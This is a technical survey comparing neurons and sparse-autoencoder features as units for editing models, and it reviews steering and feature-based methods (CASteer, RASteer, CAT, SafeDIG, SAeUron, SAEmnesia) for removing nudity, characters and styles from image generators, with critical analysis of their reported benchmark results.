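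About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, and it took at least as many SAE features to do equally well. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, where the same task took about 100 times as many units. Part of the improvement also came from the ranking method, which estimates each unit's effect with a simplified, linear version of the model. With an older ranking method, the task still took somewhat fewer SAE features than neurons. The tests covered only four kinds of sentence. In a second experiment on state capitals, the researchers traced 257 neurons for one question, picked out 23 with clear descriptions, and could change the model's answer by adjusting groups of them.

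Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons work better than outputs because the non-linear rule acts on each neuron separately. This creates pressure during training for individual neurons to take on distinct roles, with no comparable pressure on individual components of the output. Linsefors (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, arguing that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

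However, superposition can occur in MLP neurons when there are too few of them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model with many neurons but let only a few be active at once, which made the neurons highly interpretable. When they compressed its MLP layers into ordinary, denser ones, superposition appeared. Experiments would be needed to determine whether large commercial models are closer to the sparse version or the compressed one.

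Some features that SAEs and similar networks learn may duplicate neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate an MLP layer's computation. Many of their features matched a single neuron in both direction and activity. The remaining features changed when the researchers retrained the transcoders from a different random start, which is a reason to doubt that they are real parts of the model. But many of them represented concepts that no single neuron did, so neurons may not fully replace learned features.

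### What a neuron responds to and what it contributes

An MLP neuron affects the rest of the model only by adding a · w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector from the MLP's second weight matrix and a is the neuron's activation, which depends on the text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector".

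Ablating a neuron removes a · w, its activation times its output weight vector, so the effect depends on how later layers use w. If a neuron is active on every mention of weapons but w only encourages a comma, ablating it will make the model write fewer commas and leave its knowledge of weapons intact. Most older descriptions of neurons cover only the inputs that activate them. Because those inputs don't show what a unit does to the output, Bau and colleagues matched GAN channels to objects and then switched the channels off.

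Looking at contributions can also make a neuron seem less polysemantic. The companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on mentions of John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also on mentions of John the Evangelist, to whom tradition attributes one of the Gospels. In both cases the neuron adds "John", but an automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't include the name. In the cases sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

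That figure depends on how the researchers interpreted w. They used the J-lens, a method that translates an activation into concepts by averaging, over many texts, how small changes to the activation would affect the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) report that some positions in those texts add enough noise to corrupt the average, and that an improved version of the J-lens gives more reliable readings.

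Even if the 1% figure were accurate, it would not mean that editors could safely ablate the other 99% of neurons. Ablating the John neuron to make a model forget password-cracking tools would also weaken its answer about the Gospel, because the neuron makes the same single, clear contribution in both contexts. The edit might also fail, since Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons mostly represent related concepts, which makes them easier to find but puts more of the model's other facts at risk.

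### How clean are the neurons?

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made the broader claim in October 2026 that most neurons in modern language models have one main job. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, which counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Ablating it would have little effect on the model's handling of those subjects, because a weak activation makes a · w small.

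The essay also reinterprets the evidence for superposition. In one well-known case, an image model seemed to store information about cars in dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who helped find this case in 2019, now says that no later neuron does. According to the essay, a neuron usually comes to respond to apparently unrelated things because the range of what it detects grows during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string.

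*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a study from the same company, tested parts of this claim on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored after ablating the neuron.

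The comparison with random text is a fairly easy test, because random passages are seldom about anything close to a neuron's subject. But an editor needs to know whether a neuron for nudity is also active for swimwear or medical diagrams. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In Goodfire's own model, the 7.8% of neurons that the original test kept didn't include an additional expert that processes every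 token. Counting that expert, the same procedure kept about 18%, and ranking all the active neurons together brought the requirement down to 12%.

These results concern how many neurons a model uses, not what each neuron means, and inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% estimate. But if hundreds of thousands of neurons affect each token, an editor who ablates the most obvious neurons for a concept may leave others that preserve it.

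testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used, since descriptions that fit familiar text might fail on gibberish, unfamiliar patterns or jailbreaks (prompts that people design to get round a model's safeguards). For content safety, this objection is more serious than the dispute over percentages. A neuron that accounts for a concept in ordinary prompts is a poor target if a jailbreak can produce the same concept through other neurons.

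### Evidence from image generators

The 2026 neuron studies concern language models, and the evidence for image models is thinner and less consistent. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an older image classifier, with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. The share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), however, examined the original network and found that an SAE could split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features and reveal curve detectors that no single neuron showed. Both results come from InceptionV1, which labels images and doesn't generate them.

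*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) argues that polysemantic neurons make it difficult to remove concepts selectively from diffusion models, and that SAE features are better units to edit. It reports that existing methods often remove the target concept but reduce image quality. This doesn't show that polysemantic neurons cause the loss of quality, because most of those methods differ from SAE-based editing in many other ways, and some edit weights throughout the network.

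Much of the work on image generators also edits the output of cross-attention layers, which have no MLP neurons. If Arora and colleagues are right about why neurons are special, single components of that output should be poor targets, and a direction or a feature is the natural choice. The argument for neurons could still apply to the MLP layers in diffusion models. Testing it would require ablating neurons and SAE features, chosen with equal care, in the same layer of the same generator.

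For a single known target, a direction computed from average activations is a sensible first attempt, since it takes little time and provides a baseline for the other two methods. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes more sense when the developer expects to remove many concepts, or wants to look for unwanted ones without naming them first, because one trained SAE can be used for all of them.

| | Neurons | Direction from averages | SAE features |
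|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Examples for finding the right neurons | Matched prompts with and without the concept | A very large set of unlabelled activations, plus examples for choosing features |
| Training cost | None | None, beyond running the generator on the prompts | High, usually with a separate SAE for each layer |
| Ease of inspection | Good for one neuron, harder when a concept involves hundreds | Poor, since the vector doesn't show what it combines | Good for many features, though some are inactive or mixed |
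| Typical failure | Other neurons preserve the concept, or the ablated neuron also serves another subject | The direction includes something else that differed between the prompts | The concept is split across features, or a feature also supports other content |

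## Removing a concept from images by steering along a direction

Steering can remove a concept from a diffusion model's images without training. CASteer (Gaintseva et al.) finds a direction by comparing the model's activations on prompts with and without the concept, then subtracts that direction while the model generates new images. A gate limits the subtraction to activations that point along the direction. Much of the later work is on improving the direction, the gate or both.

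### Computing the directions

The first step is to write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention the concept. For Snoopy, Gaintseva and colleagues used 50 pairs such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco", taking the subjects from a standard list of animals and objects. For nudity, they combined 15 descriptions of people with 14 settings and wrote each of the 210 combinations with and without the word "nudity".

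The model then generates an image from every prompt, using the same starting noise for both prompts in a pair. At each cross-attention layer i and denoising step t, the researcher records the output at every patch of the image, averages over patches and prompts, and computes

fᵢₜ = (m⁺ᵢₜ − m⁻ᵢₜ) / ‖m⁺ᵢₜ − m⁻ᵢₜ‖,

where m⁺ is the average with the concept and m⁻ the average without it. A model with 16 cross-attention layers and 50 steps needs 800 of these directions.

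Two newer generators, SDXL (a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.4) and SANA (a diffusion transformer that still has cross-attention layers), have fast versions that can make an image in a single step. As a shortcut, Gaintseva and colleagues computed one direction per layer on the fast version and used it at every step of the full model. For SDXL, computing the directions on one older graphics processor took 7 minutes with 50 prompt pairs and 28 minutes with 210. For Snoopy, using more than 50 pairs made little difference to the results.

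A direction can encode more than the intended concept. To test this, Gaintseva and colleagues replaced the model's cross-attention outputs with the vectors for "hat", so that nothing else from the prompt could affect the image. Every hat appeared on a woman. The vectors came from prompt pairs of the form "a girl with a hat" and "a girl", and the subtraction should have cancelled the girl. Either the vectors still encoded part of that concept, or the model itself associates hats with women. In both cases, subtracting the vectors to remove hats could also change how the model draws women.

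### Setting the strength

During generation, CASteer changes the cross-attention output c at each patch to

c′ = c − β · max(⟨f, c⟩, 0) · f.

Here β is the strength, and ⟨f, c⟩ is the dot product of the direction and the output, which estimates how much of the concept is present at that patch. The max is the gate, which leaves a patch unchanged if its dot product is negative.

Making the edit proportional to the dot product removes a concept much more effectively than subtracting a fixed amount. In tests by Gaintseva and colleagues, fixed amounts lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy only from 78.5 to about 73, whereas CASteer lowered it to 48.5. (These scores use a larger scale than those of Wu and colleagues.) The larger of the two fixed amounts also damaged ordinary images, raising their FID, measured against real photographs, from 14.04 to 55.21.

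With β = 1, the edit removes exactly the part of c that lies along f. CASteer uses β = 2, which reverses that part. Gaintseva and colleagues chose this value because it leaves the activation's length unchanged. For example, if f = (0.8, 0.6), the activation (8, 6) has a dot product of 10 with f and becomes (−8, −6). Setting β = 1 did not remove the whole concept. In SDXL's images, NudeNet found 282 exposed body parts without the edit, 89 at β = 1 and 26 at β = 2, so some of the concept must lie outside f or reach the image by another route.

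Models differ in how strongly they can be steered before image quality drops. Raising the steering strength β from 2 to 4 increased the FID from 13.02 to 36.54 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but barely changed it on SDXL and SANA.

The gate becomes more important as the strength increases, because a strong edit without a gate can add the concept. Suppose a patch has a dot product of −3. With β = 4 and no gate, the new dot product is −3 + 4 × 3 = 9, so the patch now strongly contains the concept. This may be what happened on SANA, where the unedited model's images had 91 detections. CASteer without the gate left 9 detections at β = 2 but 21 at β = 4, compared with 2 at both strengths with the gate.

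Researchers usually steer all the cross-attention layers. Gaintseva and colleagues found that steering any single layer had a negligible effect. Steering only the last 36 layers of SDXL removed Van Gogh's style and changed other artists' styles less than steering every layer did, but when the concept to remove was Snoopy, it left much more of him in the images. Wu and colleagues divided the layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 into three groups. Steering one group produced nearly all of the effect for both a character and a style, and steering either of the others alone had almost none. A developer would probably have to search for the right layers again for each model.

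### Why the gate misfires

Removing one character with CASteer also changes images of other characters. Gaintseva and colleagues removed Snoopy, then compared the edited and unedited models' images of four concepts that should not have changed. The FID was 89.6 for Mickey Mouse and 81.4 for SpongeBob, but only 31.8 for dogs and 37.1 for legislators.

Wu and colleagues, who developed RASteer, traced this damage to the gate. At its default threshold, CASteer's gate opened on 65% of the activations from retained concepts and stayed shut on 21% of those from the target concept. Raising the threshold made the gate open on fewer retained-concept activations but miss more target activations, because the two sets of dot products overlap.

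The 65% is less surprising given that the gate opens at any dot product above zero. If the dot products of retained activations were spread evenly around zero, the gate would open on half of them even if f were unrelated to the retained concepts. The percentage also counts every opening equally, although a small dot product causes only a small change. Gaintseva and colleagues mapped the dot products for the Snoopy direction at one layer and step, and found high values where the model was drawing Snoopy and low values throughout images of Pikachu and a dog. Low values can still be positive, so these maps are compatible with the 65%.

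The more serious errors occur when a retained concept has a large dot product with f because it shares a component with the target. For example, two cartoon characters may both depend on a component for flat colours and thick outlines, so a direction computed from either one will include it. When Wu and colleagues steered along the unmodified direction for Sonic the Hedgehog, the model drew Snoopy as an ordinary dog.

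### Taking out the shared part

RASteer changes the direction before the gate uses it. The developer lists the concepts to keep and computes a direction for each from prompt pairs, as for the target. Wu and colleagues then find a set of vectors u₁, u₂, … of length one, all at right angles to each other, that span the retained directions. The part of f that the target shares with the retained concepts is

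s = Σ ⟨uᵢ, f⟩ uᵢ,

and the overlap o is the squared length of s. It ranges from 0, when f has nothing in common with the retained directions, to 1, when f lies entirely among them.

The obvious remedy is to subtract all of s, which puts the new direction at right angles to everything on the list. But the target may depend on the shared part as well. When Wu and colleagues removed all of it, Snoopy remained recognisable in images from which they were trying to erase him. RASteer therefore removes only a fraction 1 − o of the shared part:

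d = (f − (1 − o) s) / ‖f − (1 − o) s‖.

The update is the same as before, with d in place of f. The fraction varies between layers and denoising steps because the overlap does.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Let f = (0.8, 0.6), let the only retained direction be (1, 0), and let β = 1. The shared part is s = (0.8, 0), so the overlap is 0.8² = 0.64 and RASteer removes 36% of s from f. This leaves (0.512, 0.6), and dividing by its length of 0.79 gives d ≈ (0.65, 0.76). The table shows the effect on an activation from the target concept and one from the retained concept.

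| Direction used | Target (8, 6) becomes | Retained (10, 0) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| f, unchanged | (0, 0) | (3.6, −4.8) |
| f with all of the shared part removed | (8, 0) | (10, 0) |
| f with 36% of the shared part removed | (1.7, −1.4) | (5.8, −4.9) |

Plain steering erases the target completely but moves the retained activation by 8 units. Removing all of the shared part leaves the retained activation unchanged, but the target keeps 80% of its length. The partial version removes most of the target but still moves the retained activation by about 6.5 units, so it offers little protection when the overlap is this large.

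RASteer protects retained concepts well when they overlap little with the target, but it loses most of that protection when they overlap a lot. With an overlap of 0.1, plain steering would move a retained activation of length 10 by 3.2 units, while RASteer would move it by only 0.3. Wu and colleagues chose 1 − o as a simple default, and other rules might better balance removing the target with protecting retained concepts.

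### Results on nudity

The standard test for nudity uses the I2P prompts, which cover hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Many of these prompts lead to unsafe images without naming anything unsafe, so they are hard to handle with edits that respond to particular words.

Wu and colleagues ran every method in their comparison themselves on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the original code or weights with default settings. The table adds CASteer and several other methods to the results given earlier for SPM, UCE and RASteer. SAeUron uses a sparse autoencoder, while ESD (in two versions), MACE and RECE edit the model's weights.

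| Method | Body parts detected | FID from unedited model | LPIPS from unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 612 | – | – |
| SAeUron | 372 | 17.49 | 0.359 |
| ESD-x | 274 | 15.40 | 0.330 |
| ESD-u | 113 | 20.51 | 0.436 |
| MACE | 100 | 27.31 | 0.474 |
| RECE | 83 | 17.36 | 0.380 |
| CASteer | 24 | 17.84 | 0.351 |
| RASteer | 13 | 17.47 | 0.304 |

The two steering methods left far fewer detections than the others and changed ordinary images no more than most of the others did. RASteer's advantage over CASteer is smaller. The two have almost the same FID but differ more clearly in LPIPS. RASteer's developers ran the comparison themselves, and default settings may not have suited every competing method.

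More than half of the 612 detections in the unedited model's images were of feet, bellies and armpits, which many developers would not want to block. Excluding these three categories, the count fell from 286 to 18 with CASteer and 10 with RASteer. Detections of male genitalia changed little, from 7 in the unedited images to 8 with CASteer and 5 with RASteer. These numbers are small enough that detector errors could explain them, but a developer should look at those images before relying on the total counts.

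A stronger edit didn't always help. When Wu and colleagues raised β, which sets the strength of RASteer's edit, above its default of 2, detections reached a minimum of 4 at β = 3 and then rose to 16 at β = 4. Ordinary images changed more with each increase.

CASteer can also target several kinds of content at once. Gaintseva and colleagues averaged the directions for all seven I2P categories and subtracted the result. Q16, a classifier that detects inappropriate images, flagged 48.9% of the unedited model's images and 25.6% after the edit. The reduction was largest for sexual content, from 60.2% to 20.7%, and much smaller for hate, from 44.2% to 29.0%. Hateful images may have less in common visually than sexual ones, which would make them harder to describe with a single direction.

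### Results on characters and styles

RASteer's advantage over CASteer is clearer when the developer knows which related concepts to protect. Wu and colleagues removed Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and specified Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu as concepts to keep. CLIP still classified 35.0% of the images as Snoopy with CASteer, compared with 10.8% with RASteer. RASteer also changed the images of Mickey less, with an FID from the unedited model's images of 82, compared with 180 for CASteer.

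RASteer and CASteer removed Van Gogh's style to the same extent, at about 33%, but RASteer changed the other artists' styles much less. For Picasso, its FID was 79, compared with 200 for CASteer.

The improvement in precision didn't hold for every model. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, RASteer again removed more of Van Gogh's style than CASteer did, but it also changed the styles of Picasso, Rembrandt and Hokusai slightly more. Wu and colleagues set RASteer's strength, β, to 3 on this model and left the other methods at their defaults, which for CASteer is 2. The higher strength may partly explain both the better removal and the additional damage.

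Listing a concept as one to retain doesn't guarantee that the edit will preserve it. When Wu and colleagues removed Rembrandt's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the Van Gogh images had an FID of 184 even though Van Gogh was on the list. Concepts missing from the list have no specific protection. A developer can easily list the other characters in a test, but can't list everything that millions of users might ask for.

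### Conditioned Activation Transport

Many newer image generators have no separate cross-attention layers, so developers have to steer elsewhere in the model. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) did this with Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT). They tested it on Z-Image, a diffusion transformer that processes text and image together, and Infinity, which predicts an image as a sequence of tokens.

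They began with 2,300 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts written by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, covering 23 subcategories. In one pair, the safe prompt asks for a spiderweb tattoo on someone's elbow, and the unsafe one adds a swastika in the centre. A second model checked that the two prompts in each pair had similar meanings.

CAT averages a layer's activations over all tokens to get a single vector z̄ and then changes every token's activation z to

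z′ = z + α · C(z̄) · (T(z̄) − z̄).

T is a small neural network that turns an unsafe average into a safe one, α is the strength, and C is a gate that is either 0 or 1. The training of T minimises

‖z_safe − T(z_unsafe)‖ + λ ‖z_safe − T(z_safe)‖.

The first term rewards moving the unsafe activation to its safe partner. The second penalises any change to an activation that is already safe, so T itself learns to leave safe activations unchanged, which is part of the gate's function.

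Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared three rules for the gate:

- **A box.** The gate opens if every component of z̄ is within the range found in unsafe examples. This rule comes from earlier work.
- **An ellipsoid.** The gate opens if z̄ is close enough to the unsafe average μ, using the distance (z̄ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z̄ − μ), where Σ describes how the components vary together.
- **A classifier.** The gate opens if z̄ is more likely to belong to the unsafe examples than to the safe ones, treating each group as a bell-shaped cloud.

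The ellipsoid can fit the unsafe activations much more tightly than the box. Suppose these activations lie close to the line from (0, 0) to (10, 10). The point (9, 1) is inside the box, since both components are between 0 and 10, but it is outside the ellipsoid because it is far from the line.

The table gives the best result for each method across several gates and strengths. The second method adds the difference between the average safe and unsafe activations. The third, Linear-ACT, rescales each component separately and then adds a constant. A safety classifier evaluated the images from unsafe prompts. The CLIP score, given here on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how well images match ordinary captions.

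| Method | Z-Image: unsafe images | Z-Image: CLIP | Infinity: unsafe images | Infinity: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 0.35 | 31.7% | 0.33 |
| Difference of averages | 9.6% | 0.34 | 12.2% | 0.32 |
| Linear-ACT | 2.6% | 0.22 | 2.6% | 0.16 |
| CAT | 7.0% | 0.33 | 4.8% | 0.32 |

Without a gate, Linear-ACT produced no unsafe images on Infinity, but only because it ruined the images, whose CLIP score of 0.07 is close to noise. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that linear steering harms benign images, but their results support this only for Linear-ACT and a similar method that uses a full matrix. The difference of averages, the closest of the three to CASteer, hardly lowered the CLIP score. CAT removed unsafe content clearly more completely on Infinity, but its advantage on Z-Image was small, with 16 unsafe images instead of 22 among 230 test prompts.

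The new gates contributed less than the learned map. CAT's best result on Z-Image used no gate, and its best on Infinity used the older box. On Z-Image the ellipsoid hardly seems to have opened, since 34.8% of images remained unsafe with every method. A gate that rarely opens protects ordinary images but also fails to correct unsafe ones. Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge that, because z̄ averages over all tokens, an unsafe detail in one corner of the image may barely affect it.

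The best place to steer also differed between the two models. On Infinity, changing only the text encoder or only the image layers left about 30% of images unsafe, so both had to be changed. On Z-Image, changing only the text encoder, which represents the prompt before image generation begins, worked best. It reduced unsafe images to 2.2%, while changing only the image layers had no effect.

### SafeDIG

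Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, present SafeDIG, a method centred on choosing where in the model to edit. They tested it on FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. FLUX first processes text and image in two streams that exchange information, then merges them into one, so SafeDIG can edit the text encoder, the two-stream layers or the single-stream layers.

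It has no gate that opens and closes during generation. Instead, it ranks the possible edits in advance with the score

R = α S_sem + ρ S_bind + η S_stab − ξ C.

S_sem measures how closely the difference between safe and unsafe activations matches the name of the harmful category, and S_bind measures how closely that difference matches the image. S_stab measures how consistent the edit is across prompts and steps. C is the cost, and the Greek letters are weights that add up to one.

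The edit itself uses a sparse autoencoder trained on differences between activations from safe and harmful prompts. One option, Blend, moves an activation a part of the way towards the autoencoder's version â:

a′ = (1 − β)a + βâ.

The other, Repel, pushes the activation away from a version that the autoencoder builds only from harmful features. To cover a new category, Xue and colleagues retrain only the decoder on a few examples. They trained on six I2P categories and treated sexual content as the new category.

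For each I2P prompt they generated ten images, and counted an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it.

| Model | Unsafe images, before → after | Prompts with at least one unsafe image in ten, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 24.7% → 11.5% | 54.0% → 38.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 45.7% → 25.7% | 77.8% → 55.4% |

SafeDIG roughly halved the share of unsafe images, but the last column is more relevant to a public service, where users can try again. More than a third of the prompts on FLUX, and more than half on Stable Diffusion 3.5, still produced an unsafe image within ten attempts. The four older methods did worse on both models, but none was designed for diffusion transformers, so Xue and colleagues had to adapt them.

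In FLUX, the quality of the result depended heavily on where the edit was made. With the retrained decoder but without the ranking, editing the two-stream layers reduced the share of unsafe images to 18.9%, and editing the text encoder reduced it to 20.5%. Editing the single-stream layers left it at 24.4%, close to the starting rate. Xue and colleagues suggest that by this stage the harmful content is too closely mixed with the details of the picture.

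The autoencoder's contribution is less clear. A version of SafeDIG that kept the ranking but not the autoencoder's edit still reduced the share of unsafe images from 24.7% to 16.9%, more than half of the full improvement. Ranking edits can't make an image safer by itself, so this version must have intervened in some other way. The paper's appendix describes a rule that compares each prompt with a list of unsafe concepts, then allows, cleans up or drops the prompt. If this rule was active, some of SafeDIG's improvement came from filtering prompts.

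### Using an outside judge as the gate

A gate can also rely on a separate model instead of the image generator's internal directions, as in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (Tan, Cai and Asif, 2026). At each denoising step, the method estimates the finished image and passes the estimate to CLIP or to a language model that can read images. With the language model, it compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to whether the image contains the target. If the resulting probability that it does is above 0.5, the method adjusts the unfinished image in a direction that lowers that probability.

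The method can work early enough to be useful, since a person's identity was already visible in the estimate at step 10 of 50. The developer needs only a written list of targets, not prompt pairs, and the method works on both diffusion and flow-matching models. Because it does not use f, it avoids the problem of shared components. However, the system has to run a second model at every step and, when it intervenes, calculate how each part of the unfinished image affects that model's answer. The gate will also miss anything the judge fails to detect.

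## Removing a concept from images through learned features

One trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) can supply both the direction and the gate for many edits. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) used an SAE this way to remove styles, objects and nudity from Stable Diffusion. Most later methods build on it, although other researchers who tested it got much worse results.

### How SAeUron works

SAeUron edits the output of a single cross-attention block. To choose the block, Cywiński and Deja switched off one block at a time and looked for the one whose removal most damaged the attribute they wanted to control. They chose one block for styles and another for objects, and trained an SAE for each.

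At these blocks, the model represents the image as a grid of 16 × 16 patches. The SAE learns from the activation of every patch at every denoising step, without labels. It keeps about 32 of the most active features per patch and sets the rest to zero, rather than using a sparsity penalty.

To find the features for a concept, the researchers ran the model on prompts with and without it. They scored each feature i at each denoising step t:

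score(i, t) = μ⁺ᵢₜ / Σⱼ μ⁺ⱼₜ − μ⁻ᵢₜ / Σⱼ μ⁻ⱼₜ.

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are a feature's average activations with and without the concept, and each sum covers all the features. For example, if the concept is cats, a feature that accounts for 30% of the total activation when there is a cat and 2% otherwise scores 0.28. A feature for plain backgrounds that accounts for 25% and 24% scores 0.01. Most features scored close to zero, so few were specific to any one concept.

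During generation, SAeUron checks whether a chosen feature's activation f is above its average for that step. If it is, the new activation is

f′ = γ · μ⁺ · f,

where γ is a negative number that sets the strength. If f = 4, μ⁺ = 0.5 and γ = −10, the result is −20. The edit therefore goes well beyond ablation, which would set f to zero. For styles, changing one feature with γ = −1 was enough. For objects, Cywiński and Deja had to tune both γ and the number of features separately for each object.

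### Results on styles and objects

The main test was UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 kinds of object and 50 artistic styles. It uses a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that its developers fine-tuned on stylised pictures. Classifiers then label the object and style in each image. In the table, "removed" is the percentage of images prompted to show the target in which the classifier did not recognise it. The other columns give the percentage of retained concepts that the classifiers still recognised. SalUn, ESD and UCE edit the model's weights, and their results come from the benchmark.

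| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 95.8 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |

SAeUron had the best average, mainly because it removed styles without damaging much else. It removed objects less thoroughly, leaving about a fifth of them recognisable. It also worked well on many targets at once. When Cywiński and Deja removed 49 of the 50 styles together, the classifier still recognised the remaining style in 96.7% of images and the objects in 95.0%.

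A ruined image also counts as a successful removal, because the classifier can't recognise the target in it.

### Why one team counted 18 body parts and another 372

To remove nudity, Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 30,000 ordinary photo captions and the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman". They chose features that were active on those two prompts but not on a sample of the captions. On the I2P prompts, the number of exposed body parts fell from 743 to 18. Images from ordinary captions were almost as realistic as before, with an FID of 14.37 compared with 14.04 for the unedited model.

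When Wu and colleagues tested SAeUron with its default settings, nudity detections fell only from 612 to 372, so 61% remained, compared with 2% in the original study. Bellies were the largest remaining group, falling from 166 to 130. Detections of female breasts fell by about half, from 182 to 92.

The two teams must have generated or scored the images differently, because their starting counts differ. But this can't explain most of the gap, since Wu and colleagues' own method left 13 detections in the same test. More likely, the default settings were too weak or the edit used the wrong features. The teams' results also differ on styles. In Wu and colleagues' test, CLIP still classified 98.8% of the Van Gogh images as Van Gogh after SAeUron was applied, although SAeUron had removed nearly all the styles in UnlearnCanvas. An SAE trained for one generator and set of concepts may have no good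 feature for a concept outside that set.

Small differences in the code can also change the strength of the edit. At each denoising step, Stable Diffusion makes one prediction with the prompt, p, and one without it, u, then combines them as u + w(p − u), where w is often 7.5. At that value, shifting only p moves the result 7.5 times as far as shifting both p and u by the same amount. eval-learn, a software package that includes its own version of SAeUron, edits only the prediction made with the prompt. A strength setting that works in that version could be much too weak in one that edits both.

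The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered. A developer using SAeUron would have to tune it on their own generator and can't assume that either number will apply. Gaintseva and colleagues probably copied the 18 detections they list for SAeUron from Cywiński and Deja, because the two studies report the same number despite having different counts for the unedited model. The matching number is therefore not independent support for the original result.

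### Gathering a concept into one feature

SAeUron often has to change several features to remove one object. Its most important features for dogs, for example, included ones for ears and paws. Suppressing too few of them may leave a recognisable dog, but suppressing more may also alter images of cats and bears, which have ears and paws too.

*SAEmnesia* addresses this problem by training the SAE to represent each concept with one feature. After ordinary training, it assigns each concept the feature with the highest SAeUron score. It then continues training with an additional penalty whenever the concept is present:

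−log σ(v), with σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ),

where v is the assigned feature's activation before the SAE discards the weaker features. The penalty is 0.69 at v = 0 but only 0.05 at v = 3, so training pushes the assigned feature to respond strongly. Another penalty discourages the features for objects and styles from rising and falling together. The labels come from the prompts, so they cost little, but the developer has to decide which concepts to label before training.

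Because SAEmnesia changes only one feature, the developer no longer has to search for the best number of features, which cuts the number of settings to try by 96.67%, to one thirtieth. The paper also reports that SAEmnesia scores 91.51% on objects in UnlearnCanvas, 9.22 percentage points above SAeUron, but most of that gap depends on which SAeUron result is the baseline. The paper gives SAeUron an average of 82.29%, whereas the three object scores that Cywiński and Deja published average 89.96%, which would reduce the improvement to 1.55 points.

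Nudity remained spread across features even after this training. Suppressing the top feature left 47 detections on the I2P prompts, while suppressing the top two left 9. A broad concept like nudity may not fit into one feature.

### When a feature detects a concept but can't remove it cleanly

The lead developer of SAEmnesia later found that the method damages many of the images it edits. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a model that can read images to check for faults such as grey blobs, blank areas and ghostly outlines. It found them in 2% of images from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57% of those edited with SAeUron and 49.8% of those edited with SAEmnesia. The true rate may be higher, because on a smaller set of SAEmnesia's images, people found faults in 90.7% and the model found them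 in only 39.5%.

The patches where the features were active nevertheless followed the object's outline closely, especially in the later denoising steps. The damage came from giving those features large negative activations, which the SAE never produces by itself. SAeUron and SAEmnesia use strengths as low as γ = −30. Cassano and colleagues compared activations before and after editing at a typical strength. With SAeUron, 27.6% of the values were outside the original range, and many activations were several times their usual length. The later layers had never received such inputs in training.

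SAeUron and SAEmnesia also replace the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it, which loses some information. But this loss can't be the only cause of the faults. Cassano and colleagues tested two other SAEs by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the original activation instead of replacing it, and still found faults in 43.1% and 61% of images.

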